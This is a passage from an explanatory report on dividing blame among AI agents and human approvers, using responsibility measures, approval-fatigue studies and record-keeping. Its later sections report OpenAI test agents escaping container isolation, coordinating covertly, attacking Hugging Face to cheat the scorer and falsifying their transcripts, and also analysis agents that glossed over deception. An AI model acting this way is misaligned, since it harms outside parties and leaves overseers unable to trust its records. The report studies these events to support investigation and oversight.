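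The same difficulty arises if the company asks its approvers one at a time and stops after two consents. Suppose the first two consent, so nobody asks the third. If the third would have refused, either of the first two could have stopped the payment, and each has a degree of 1. If the third would have consented, the modified definition gives each of them 1/2, because we have to hold fixed the fact that the third never consented. A log can show that nobody asked the third approver, but not how the third would have answered. Alechina and colleagues suggest presuming, unless there is evidence to the contrary, that people would have done their assigned tasks. If the third approver's task was to refuse suspicious payments, the first two each have a degree of 1 under this presumption. The third approver's earlier decisions might be evidence against it.

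### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it was a method for dividing the gains from cooperation. To apply it to a loss, imagine adding the contributors one at a time in a random order. In each order, the loss is due to whichever contributor completes the set of conditions for it. A contributor's share is the proportion of all possible orders in which it does this. In symbols, with n contributors,

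φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of contributors that does not include j, and v(S) is the probability of the loss when only the contributors in S are present.

Suppose the agent requests the payment and all three approvers consent, when two consents are enough. The request completes the conditions if it comes third or fourth, which happens in half of the possible orders, so the agent's share is 1/2. The approvers split the other half equally and get 1/6 each. These shares always add up to the total effect, but degrees of responsibility do not always do so. Even when the degrees are rescaled to add up to 100%, they give a different division.

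| Contributor | Degree of responsibility | Degree rescaled | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's request | 1 | 40% | 50% |
| Each approver's consent | 1/2 | 20% | 16.7% |
| Total | 2.5 | 100% | 100% |

If the agent's supplier had to pay the share assigned to the request, it would owe $40,000 of a $100,000 loss under one method and $50,000 under the other. Both methods use the same votes and the same rule, so more logging could not show which is right. The parties have to choose a method on other grounds, preferably before a loss occurs.

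The Shapley value also depends on the list of contributors. If investigators add the open account check, the request and the check get 35% each and each approver falls to 10%. The degrees of responsibility stay at 1 for the request and 1/2 for each approval. A supplier could therefore reduce its Shapley share by persuading investigators to list more necessary conditions. Investigators also have to decide what counts as a contributor being absent. An absent approver might be one who refused or one who was never asked.

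Causal Agent Replay counts a step as present if the replay keeps its recorded action, and as absent if the agent makes that decision again. Shah tested the method on an artificial three-step run that failed only if two particular steps both went wrong. The true total effect on the failure rate was 0.91, which implies that each of those two steps would go wrong in 30% of new attempts. Redrawing either one while keeping the other would lower the failure rate by 0.7. Adding those two effects gives 1.4, because part of the effect is counted twice. The Shapley estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about 0 for the third, and they summed to 0.909. The formula gives an exact share of 0.455 for each of the two steps. The calculation therefore works where the answer is known, but real runs are longer and their steps are less independent.

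The replays use the most resources. A run of 20 steps has about a million combinations of kept and redrawn steps, and each combination needs several replays to estimate its failure rate, so Shah's tool samples random orders of the steps and stops when it reaches a set budget. A smaller budget gives less precise shares of responsibility. One order of 20 steps still involves 21 combinations, so 100 orders with ten replays per combination would take 21,000 replays. The tool reruns the replays when a combination recurs, because reusing the earlier result would make the estimates look more certain than they are.

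Some of these combinations also make little sense. If the replay redraws the choice of account but keeps the recorded payment, the agent may choose the supplier's real account and then pay the fraudster anyway. The shares of responsibility depend partly on how often such runs end in a loss.

### Agents that act several times

A multi-step agent may contribute to a failure through several of its actions. Alechina and colleagues assign such an agent a degree of responsibility of m/k, where m is the number of its own actions in the cause, and use the cause and witness that maximize m/k. The contractor who failed at two tasks would have a degree of 2/2 = 1 if the cable layer had been willing to work, and 2/3 otherwise.

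Triantafyllou and colleagues object that an agent gets a lower degree of responsibility if it would have repeated its mistake. Suppose that if the invoice agent had not requested the payment at one step, it would have done so at the next. Its actual request is then a cause only if we hold fixed the fact that it made no second request, so its degree is 1/2. An agent that would have asked only once has a degree of 1. Scaffolds often retry failed actions, so a supplier could halve its agent's degree by adding a retry that made the agent more dangerous. Triantafyllou and colleagues exclude an agent's own actions when counting the circumstances that must be held fixed, which gives both agents a degree of 1.

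They also object to using only one cause for each agent, because an agent that could have prevented the outcome in many ways had more power over it. They instead use a weighted average over all the causes and the circumstances under which each operates. In one experimental five-round card game, two teammates drew 0–0 with their opponents, and the analysis found 19 combinations of causes, alternative moves and circumstances. As the averaging method used more of this information, the larger share of responsibility moved from one teammate to the other, partly because the second teammate could have won the game with any of three other opening cards, while the first had only two.

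The division of responsibility also depends on which actions count as causes. When the researchers reclassified actions an agent had taken with different information from what it would have had in the imagined game, the two agents' degrees of responsibility changed by a combined maximum of 50% to 112%, depending on the method. For language models, investigators would have to estimate by replay what each agent would have done next, so their figures would be less certain than these.

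### Groups that could have acted together

Measuring each person's blame separately can miss a failure to coordinate. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) imagine 100 fishermen at a lake where the fish will die out if at least ten fishermen overfish. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, so he sees no point in holding back. They all overfish, and the fish die out. If blame depends only on what each person could have changed alone, each fisherman's blameworthiness is close to 0, although the group could have prevented the outcome.

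Friedenberg and Halpern therefore begin with the group. They compare the probability of the harm with what it would have been under some feasible form of coordination, such as fines for overfishing. The group's blameworthiness is the largest value, over all such alternatives, of

(reduction in the probability of harm) × (N − extra cost) / N

where N sets how much weight cost receives. If the fishermen had no common language, coordinating would have been very costly and their blameworthiness would be low.

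The Shapley value then divides the result among the members. It is the only method that meets three conditions: the shares add up to the group's total, renaming the members doesn't change their shares, and a member who contributes at least as much to every possible subgroup in one case as in another gets at least as large a share.

Suppose each of the three approvers expected each of the others to consent 95% of the time. With two consents required, one approver's refusal would have lowered the chance of the payment by only about 10 percentage points. But if they had agreed that one of them would call the supplier about every new account, the chance might have fallen from 99% to 5%. If that agreement would have taken almost no effort, the group's blameworthiness is about 0.94, or 0.31 for each approver. Investigators would need to know how the approvers could communicate and who had the authority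 to set up such a procedure.

The probabilities and costs are harder to establish. In Friedenberg and Halpern's example, five members of a seven-member committee vote against a bill that needs four votes to pass. One of the five could have changed her own vote at a cost of 2,000, or joined the others in applying social pressure. By her estimates, the group's blameworthiness is 0.390 and hers is 0.073. If changing her vote would have cost only 500, her share rises to 0.120 while the group's total stays the same. If she believes social pressure is less effective, the group's total falls to 0.317 but her share rises to 0.079. Friedenberg and Halpern leave open whose estimates to use. Their definition also allows each person only one action, so it does not yet cover an agent that takes many steps.

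Some philosophers doubt that a group's responsibility can always be divided. Friedenberg and Halpern cite David Cooper's comparison with a stew, whose flavour comes from the combination of ingredients and not from a specific amount added by each. On this view, investigators could hold the approval team responsible without assigning a percentage to each member.

### Does adding approvers dilute everyone's share?

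If a payment needs two consents and ten approvers all consent, eight of them would have to change their votes before each of the remaining two became decisive. Each approver's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/9, compared with 1 if there had been only two approvers. A company could reduce everyone's degree of responsibility by adding people who sign whatever they receive. This seems perverse, since the extra approvers make a bad payment more likely to go through.

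Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure. It shows how close someone was to being decisive, and engineers can use it to assess how well a system tolerates faults. A low degree for every approver is a useful warning that no single refusal would have stopped the payment, but it does not mean that each approver was less careless. Investigators can also treat the approval team as a single contributor, which has a degree of 1 regardless of its size because the team could have stopped the payment.

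An approver's degree of responsibility falls only when more approvers consent than the payment requires. If all ten approvers must consent, each still has a degree of 1. An approver's Shapley value falls as more required approvers are added, even though any one of them could still have stopped the payment alone. The agent's request and a single required approver get 1/2 each, while the request and ten required approvers get 1/11 each.

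Felsenthal and Machover (2008), in *A Note on Measuring Voters’ Responsibility*, regard this kind of result as a reason not to start with a fixed total. They compare two committees of three in which everyone votes yes. Each member's share of the total is 1/3 whether the proposal needed two votes or three, even though each member had a veto only when it needed three. They instead measure the probability that a voter could have blocked the proposal, across all the ways of voting that would have passed it. This probability is 1/2 when two votes are needed and 1 when three are needed, the same as the degree of responsibility. The two measures can differ in larger votes. In the 11–0 election, Felsenthal and Machover's measure gives each voter about 0.25, while the degree of responsibility is 1/6.

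Dividing a fixed total can also reward bad behaviour. In another of their examples, 11 units of a toxin are enough to kill the fish in a river. One firm dumps 6 units, a second dumps 5 and five others dump 1 each. A method that divides responsibility in proportion to how often each firm would be decisive gives the largest polluter 47.8%. If that firm takes over one of the small firms and dumps 7 units, its share falls to 47.2%. The Shapley value avoids this paradox here, raising the firm's share from 52.4% to 53.3%. Felsenthal and Machover accept that an authority may need shares to divide a fixed fine, but they would derive those shares from an absolute measure and expect some odd results.

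The degree of responsibility has the opposite weakness, because it ignores how many others were equally decisive. The only voter in a 1–0 election has a degree of 1, and so does each of the winner's voters in a 100–99 election. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that responsibility may seem more diffuse in the larger election, and mention the Shapley value as a way to distinguish the two. Dividing the result equally among the winning voters gives the only voter in the first election a share of 1 and each of the winner's 100 voters in the second a share of 1/100.

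Neither measure accounts for what anyone expected of a contributor. In *A Difference-Making Framework for Intuitive Judgments of Responsibility*, Lagnado and Gerstenberg describe a candidate for a city council in Kentucky who tied with his opponent at 669 votes each. His wife had not voted because he had told her that one vote would not matter. Her failure to vote has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the tie, but he did not blame her. Lagnado and Gerstenberg argue that people's judgements also depend on how critical someone's contribution seemed beforehand. In the payment case, an approver whom the company had named as the last safeguard might seem more responsible than one named only as a substitute, even if both had the same degree of responsibility. Investigators can allow for this only if the record includes the role the company assigned to each person.

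The law often holds each wrongdoer liable for the whole loss, so these figures may not determine how much the victim can recover from any one wrongdoer. Friedenberg and Halpern expect shares to matter when a wrongdoer who has paid in full tries to recover part of the money from the others. They cite work by Ferey and Dehez, who found that Shapley shares fit some earlier court decisions in cases where the damage from each act depended on the acts before it.

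## What must be recorded about the person who approved the action?

In the payment case, the approver could have stopped the payment by refusing, so the approval has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the loss. This holds whether the approver ignored an obvious warning or saw nothing suspicious. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a second measure, the degree of blame, which depends on what the person knew before acting.

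### Degree of blame

People who are about to act are often unsure of the facts and of how the world works. An approver may not know who owns an account, or whether the bank can recall a payment. Chockler and Halpern represent this uncertainty as a set K of situations that the person considers possible. Each situation is a causal model M together with a context u, and has a probability Pr(M, u). The degree of blame is the expected degree of responsibility:

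db = Σ dr(M, u) × Pr(M, u)

The sum is over every situation in K, and dr(M, u) is the degree of responsibility the action would have for the harm in that situation.

In their example, a firing squad of ten marksmen shoots a prisoner. One rifle holds live bullets and the others hold blanks, and no marksman knows which is which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. But if each marksman thinks every rifle is equally likely to be the live one, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A marksman who was wrongly certain that his rifle held blanks would have a degree of responsibility of 1 and a degree of blame of 0.

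Suppose the approver's screen showed only the supplier's name, and the approver put the chance of fraud at 0.02. Consenting has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the loss if the request was fraudulent, and 0 if it was honest, because there would be no loss. The degree of blame is therefore 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.02. Now suppose the screen also showed that the account had changed the day before. If a reasonable person who saw this would have put the chance of fraud at 0.4, the degree of blame by that standard is 0.4. The log contains the same consent event in both cases, so investigators can tell them apart only with a record of the screen.

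The record should also include what the screen showed about the other safeguards. Suppose that the account check, when it works, stops nine in ten fraudulent requests and no honest ones. An approver who believed that this request had passed a working check should have lowered the estimated probability of fraud from 0.4 to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.6), or about 0.06. But someone had switched the list off. If the screen showed "account check passed", the approver had a good reason for the lower figure, and much of the fault lies with whoever wrote that message.

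### Whose beliefs count?

Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose patient dies because the doctor prescribed a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, which the patient had. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 relative to what the doctor actually believed. A lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known about the side effect, which is well documented in the medical literature, and should have measured the patient's blood pressure. The degree of blame is high if it is calculated from the beliefs the doctor would then have had. Different legal theories have used the person's actual beliefs, the beliefs the person should have had, and the beliefs the person held after the event.

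An approver's actual beliefs matter when investigators suspect intent, since an approver who knew about the fraud is fully to blame whatever the screen showed. But a standard based only on actual beliefs would excuse careless approvers. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, give the example of a driver who has had several beers, thinks an accident unlikely and runs over a pedestrian. They would not use the driver's own estimate of the risk to judge blame. For a doctor who was too lazy to read a warning, they would use the probability the doctor would have assigned after reading it.

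The standard can also include inquiries the person should have made, such as the blood pressure test. If the company's procedure required approvers to call the supplier about any changed account, the degree of blame depends on what the approver would have believed after the call. The real supplier would have denied the change, so the chance of fraud and the degree of blame would both have been close to 1. The degree of blame for the same click can therefore be 0.02, 0.4 or nearly 1, depending on the standard. To choose the standard, investigators need the procedure in force that day and evidence that the approver had received it.

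Beliefs formed after the event are a poor basis for judging an approver, because by then everyone, including the investigators, knows that the account was fraudulent. That knowledge may make the warning signs look clearer than they were. Investigators could guard against this with a human version of resampling, in which they show the recorded screen, mixed in with ordinary requests, to other approvers who have not heard of the loss, and count how many refuse. The count would not settle whether the approver met the standard, which concerns how people should react to the screen rather than how they usually do. If most people approve bad requests, judging by average behaviour would excuse nearly everyone.

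### What else could the approver have done?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness, unlike the degree of blame, takes into account what the person could have done instead and at what cost. It compares the person's action with each available alternative, using the same formula that Friedenberg and Halpern later applied to groups. The cost term covers cases like that of Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Doing so would have reduced the probability of Tom's death from 1 to 0, but few people would blame Bob for not doing it.

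Suppose that the chance of a loss after consent was 0.4 and that N is 100. The costs below are invented.

| Alternative to consenting | Chance of loss | Extra cost | Blameworthiness relative to this alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone the supplier first | 0.02 | 5 | 0.36 |
| Refuse and risk a late fee | 0 | 50 | 0.20 |
| Refuse and risk dismissal | 0 | 95 | 0.02 |

If the approver could have telephoned, their degree of blameworthiness is (0.4 − 0.02) × (100 − 5) / 100, or about 0.36, because the largest value counts. It would be 0.02 if the only phone number on file came from the forged email and the company dismissed people who held up payments. Investigators therefore need to know which options the screen offered, what contact details the approver had, and what happened to people who had refused requests before.

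An alternative affects blameworthiness only if it would have made the harm less likely. Beckers objects that this can leave nobody responsible. If every member of a firing squad loads live bullets and knows that the others will fire, no single shot changes the probability of death. A similar problem arises with the manager who signs whatever the approver refuses. An approver who knew about this habit could not have reduced the risk, so the approver's blameworthiness would be 0, and the manager never saw the request.

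Beckers would also hold a person responsible if some alternative would have left the harm equally likely but made that person less likely to cause it. The approver meets this condition, because after a refusal the payment would have depended on the manager's signature. Beckers gives priority to the probability of the harm itself, and he illustrates why with a bomb wired to two switches. An assassin who turns on his switch raises the probability of an explosion from 0.6 to 1 but lowers the probability that his choice will be its cause from 0.6 to 0.4. His choice would be acceptable if people only had to minimize their chance of causing harm.

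It is therefore worth recording whether the approver knew that refusals went to the manager. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat this knowledge as a complete excuse, while Beckers does not treat it as an excuse but allows that it may reduce the degree of responsibility.

### How carefully do people approve agents' actions?

The best evidence on how well people review an agent's requests for permission to run commands comes from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that a tester had approved, and missed only six that a tester had caught.

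Anthropic was promoting the classifier, and the testers had less to lose than a real approver because they were not working on their own projects. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands that Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may not explain the whole difference, because testers who clicked without reading may have been more likely to reach 50 requests.

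Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention approval fatigue. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the product's permission requests. That figure alone proves little, because most requests are harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, which suggests that people do exercise judgement when they have something substantial to judge.

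Programmers' own accounts are consistent with this. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may only reflect fatigue.

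People who are generally careful may still approve actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 70% for developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, compared with 43% for those who did not. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. A record that an approver completed fraud training therefore shows what the approver should have known, but little about how closely they reviewed the action.

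Reviewers may also become more lenient with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code submitted by agents. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code fell over the same months. The agents may have improved, in which case some of the extra trust was reasonable.

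Payment approvers may have more in common with the participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). None of the 113 participants worked in software. They supervised a simulated agent through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The screen described each action in plain language, including any amount or recipient, yet participants who reviewed every action individually approved 40% of the actions that overreached. Some of these were mild, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% approved. But 35% let the agent read their bank transactions.

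Yan also let some participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions that the agent asked them about. They reported feeling as much in control as the other participants did. An approver's later claim to have checked everything is therefore weak evidence, even if sincere.

Some requests don't show enough on the screen for the user to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but authorises whatever code that file contains. A payment screen that says only "Pay invoice 4471?" is similarly uninformative.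 According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in real products show a raw command on a single line, while file edits and approvals of whole plans get fuller displays, such as previews of changes.

### Records for judging an approval

The definitions and the experiments together suggest what a company should keep for each approval.

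| Record | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|
| The screen as displayed, including anything visible only after scrolling or clicking | What the approver could have known |
| Relevant facts that the system held but did not display | Whether the design of the screen was at fault |
| Warnings, and how often the same warning appeared on other requests | How seriously a reasonable person would have taken them |
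| When the request appeared on the screen and when the approver answered | Whether there was time to read it |
| The number of requests that day, and the answers | Whether fatigue was likely |
| The available options, and the consequences of earlier refusals | Whether the approver had real power to refuse |
| The procedure in force and the approver's training | What the approver should have known and done |
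| Whether consent came from a click, a standing rule or a time limit | Whether anyone considered this request at all |

The frequency of a warning can matter more than its wording. Suppose 2% of requests are fraudulent and a warning appears on every fraudulent one. If it also appears on 95% of honest requests, a reasonable person who sees it should still put the chance of fraud at about 2%. If it appears on only 2% of honest requests, the chance is about 50%. A screenshot of the warning would look the same in both cases, so investigators also need records of requests that caused no harm.

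The record should show how long the request was on the approver's screen, because the response time also includes any wait before the approver opened it. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the median time between the submission of code and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, while the number of comments fell. The code had probably spent longer waiting in a queue. Yan's participants spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 approvals, or about eight seconds each. That is enough time to read an amount and a name, but not to compare an account number with an earlier invoice.

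A log may mark a request "approved" even though nobody made a decision about it. Anthropic found that 62% of its coding tool's users had at some point either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. If the payment approver had clicked a similar button in March, the software might have recorded consent to the fraudulent payment in June without showing the approver the payment. Other systems might record consent if the approver doesn't respond within an hour. Investigators would then have to judge the click in March, or the failure to respond, by what the approver knew at that time. They would also need to know who chose the default.

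Perhaps few companies have these records now. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions, and a log of actions would still lack most of the items in the table.

### Does the approver take the blame for the system?

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examines several well-known accidents involving automated systems and their press coverage, and argues that responsibility may fall on a person who had only limited control over what the system did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, the nearest human operator in a moral crumple zone absorbs the blame while the technological system remains intact. This can happen by accident or by design.

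An approver can easily become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a failure they had little control over. The company can cite the approval as proof that a human made the decision, even if its own screen made the new account number hard to find among forty other fields. An incident record that contains only the approver's name and the time of the click supports the company's account because it omits the conditions under which the person approved the action.

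Approval must still carry some duty, or it would not be a safeguard. Colleagues rely on it, and an approver who could never be at fault would have little reason to read what they approve. As in the drunk driver's case, people should not be able to escape blame by making themselves inattentive. Beckers also notes that some responsibility comes with a role and does not depend on causation, such as a captain's responsibility for everything that happens on the ship. Someone who accepts the job of approving payments may take on this kind of responsibility.

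These positions are compatible if the approver's duty covers only what the approver is able to do. Suppose the company sends its approver 240 requests in an eight-hour day, which allows two minutes for each. Calling every supplier for ten minutes would take 40 hours, so nobody could reasonably demand it. But if only three requests involve changed accounts, those calls would take half an hour, and the company could fairly expect them if the screen shows which three they are.

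If the screen does not identify them, investigators can apply the degree of blame to the people who designed the screen or set the workload, since they also acted before the loss and had beliefs about what might go wrong. After experiments like Anthropic's, a company can hardly claim it expected a tired approver to catch nearly every fraudulent request. Blaming the company does not clear the approver, because degrees of blame need not add up to 1.

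### The cost of monitoring approvers

A record of the screen mostly shows the company's software, so keeping it intrudes little on the approver. The company can save the layout version and the values displayed, which take up far less space than video. It should also save the display size, since a warning that is immediately visible on a desktop computer may be visible only after scrolling on a phone.

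Timings and approval rates are more sensitive, because managers can use them against people. A company that ranks approvers by speed will encourage faster clicking, and one that investigates fast approvals will teach people to leave a request open for a minute before clicking. Supervising agents is already tiring. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 63% of developers rated at least five of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding. A company could reduce the harm by storing personal timings separately and allowing access to them only after a loss.

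Yu and colleagues suggest auditing reviewers who approve many submissions in a row. For payments, such audits could single out people who have done nothing wrong. If one request in a thousand is fraudulent, there is a 90% chance that a run of 100 requests contains no fraud, so a careful approver would often approve all of them. Planting an occasional fake request, as Anthropic did, measures attention more directly. But it adds to the workload, and approvers might come to assume that any suspicious request is a test.

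Eye-tracking would be a more intrusive way to check whether someone had read a warning. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly overall. Eye-tracking could therefore show that an approver looked at the new account number, but not that they noticed anything wrong with it.

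## How can investigators tell whether the records are complete and unaltered?

The tests described so far assume that the record is accurate. If someone changed the approver's log after the loss, or a crash erased the ten minutes in which the agent read the email, investigators could apply every test correctly and still blame the wrong party. An agent that can use a computer may also be able to access the files that record its actions. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing tried to falsify their records while breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

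### The break-in at Hugging Face

To run ExploitGym, a test of how well agents can exploit flaws in software, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in isolated software environments called containers. It intended the agents to have no contact with each other. Many of the tasks turned out to be impossible to solve in the required way. All the agents fetched software packages from a shared store called Artifactory, and on July 8 some of them worked out how to leave messages for each other there.

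Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reconstructed what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat. From July 11, they ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers and copied private data. Hugging Face shut them out on July 13, but OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until July 20.

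### What the investigators had

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's run, including its raw reasoning, and a copy of the message board, which held over 70,000 messages and files. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. The records had several gaps.

| Gap | Extent | What it makes harder to establish |
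|---|---|---|
| No times for individual actions | All the transcripts | Which of two agents acted first |
| Activity lost when containers reset | About 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the board | What an agent did just before a reset |
| Communication elsewhere | At most 5% of the messages within Artifactory, by OpenAI's estimate, and some outside it | Where an agent got a piece of information |
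| Falsified tool-call entries | At least 96 transcripts, or over 7% | What the agent really ran, and what came back |
| No access to the main model | The model behind about 95% of the agents involved | Whether a change to the input would have stopped the attack |

The investigators filled the first gap by estimating the missing times. Agents sometimes saw the real time, for example in a web server's reply, and the investigators spaced the other actions evenly between those points. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from their neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. Because known times tend to cluster, the test gives little evidence of how accurate the method is over long stretches without one. In the payment case, the order of two requests to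 the bank determines which agent caused the loss, so an error of a few seconds could reverse the verdict.

The agents falsified entries because they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify cheats. In one transcript, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears with the result "SPOOFTEST". All the falsifications Wijk and colleagues found were small, easily spotted tests like this one. A careful falsification would look like an ordinary entry, so they could not rule out having missed some. They argue that agents capable of perfect forgeries would probably have left some half-successful attempts, and they found none. This is reasonable, but their automated search missed several falsifications they had already found by other means.

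OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, and told the investigators that its own researchers could not use it either. Without the model, nobody could replay the runs with edited inputs, as Anthropic did for its own incidents. The conclusions about motive therefore rest mostly on what the agents wrote. The agreed scope did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

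### How complete were the transcripts?

At first, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 such messages and traced 25%. It concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

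OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for the text that marked entries on the board. The investigators drew another 100 messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six only to an agent. They could not trace the remaining one. Some of the six came from the hours after a transcript cut off. Two came from an agent that later wrote that it did not remember sending them; a reset had erased its activity.

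From a sample of 100, Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their transcripts produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of it. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 95% to nearly 100% for the agents' share of the activity, and from 86% to 97% for the share the transcripts contain. The overall result is clear enough, but the sample alone doesn't quite support "well over 95%".

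The check works because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. It can't reveal anything missing from both. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board might appear in neither, and a message deleted from the board could not be sampled. The check also counts all messages equally, regardless of importance, so the missing few per cent could include a decisive step.

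A company could run the same check on its payment agents in both directions. To check for missing agent records, it could draw 100 transfers from the bank's ledger and look for the step that requested each one. To check for missing bank records, it could draw 100 requests from the agents' logs and look for the bank's response to each.

Completeness matters most for claims that something never happened. The investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human. If one agent had tried once, and gaps in the records fell at random, even a perfect search would have an almost one in ten chance of missing the attempt. Missing records don't weaken a finding that something did happen in this way. The falsified entries were discovered only during the third visit, after OpenAI had supplied the larger set of records.

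### Records held by someone else

Hugging Face reconstructed the attack without any of OpenAI's transcripts. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's summary, which covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, grouped into about 6,280 clusters. The agents had taken over a computer rented by another company and used it as a base. While stopping the attack, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that computer and compared them with the logs of its own systems.

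The agents had full control of the rented computer and could have altered its logs, but investigators could check those logs against Hugging Face's own. Hugging Face's account also provides a check on OpenAI's. For example, Hugging Face reports that it cut off the attackers on July 13, and the transcripts show agents losing access that day, so each company had its own evidence for the date.

Outside records have limits too. Hugging Face could not see the reasoning traces, and inferred that "the agent" was trying to steal the test's solutions. The transcripts showed hundreds of agents, most of which seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In the payment case, the bank's ledger could prove which account received the money and when, but not why the agent chose that account or how many agents were involved.

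A second account can also expose details that need checking. OpenAI's technical report states that one agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials on July 10, while Wijk and colleagues mention two working ones. The two accounts may describe the same find in different ways. Investigators could settle this by reading the original message on the board, so they should keep the entries a summary is based on as well as the summary.

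### AI agents as readers of the evidence

A single transcript was often many millions of tokens long, so the investigators could read only small parts themselves. They relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and used about $400,000 of computing that OpenAI provided free. The agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

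The analysis agents were also too charitable. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. The agent that analysed the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that their analysis agents had lied to them, though they noticed no case of it. They also say they could not have done the work in the time available without these agents.

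Hugging Face also had to use AI, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours what would usually take days. The evidence was therefore also read by a model from a different developer. Investigators who must use a model from the family under suspicion could have an unrelated model repeat part of the work, and compare both results with passages a person has read in full.

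### Who decides what investigators see?

OpenAI set the dates, chose which data to share, and could remove non-public information from the investigators' report. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on the seven questions, six of which closely resemble ones METR had already proposed. Fortune (2026) asked why the outside investigators had only six days and no access to the main model. Congressman Greg Casar (2026) objected in a letter to OpenAI that supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for releasing the logs. Senator Josh Hawley complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its own report, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

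Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They took no payment beyond the free computing, and they praise OpenAI for inviting them back twice and answering their questions. They disclose that worry about discouraging other companies from admitting investigators affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their findings. Platformer adds that no law required OpenAI to publish this much detail.

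I think the objection to the dates is the strongest. Casar notes that the date limit excluded the message boards agents had used since May and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems after July 13. By July 19, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the main board, and OpenAI copied the board on July 20. The investigators think it unlikely that agents altered it, but they couldn't check because they had no transcripts from those last days. The date limit therefore also weakened their answers about the period they were allowed to study.

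Releasing all the logs to the public would also expose working attack methods and possibly credentials. An investigator with the power to demand specific records could avoid both problems. In a thread reposted by The Code, one of the investigators wrote that they had gained "some understanding of the events", but that incidents like this are difficult to investigate and likely to become more so.

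### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

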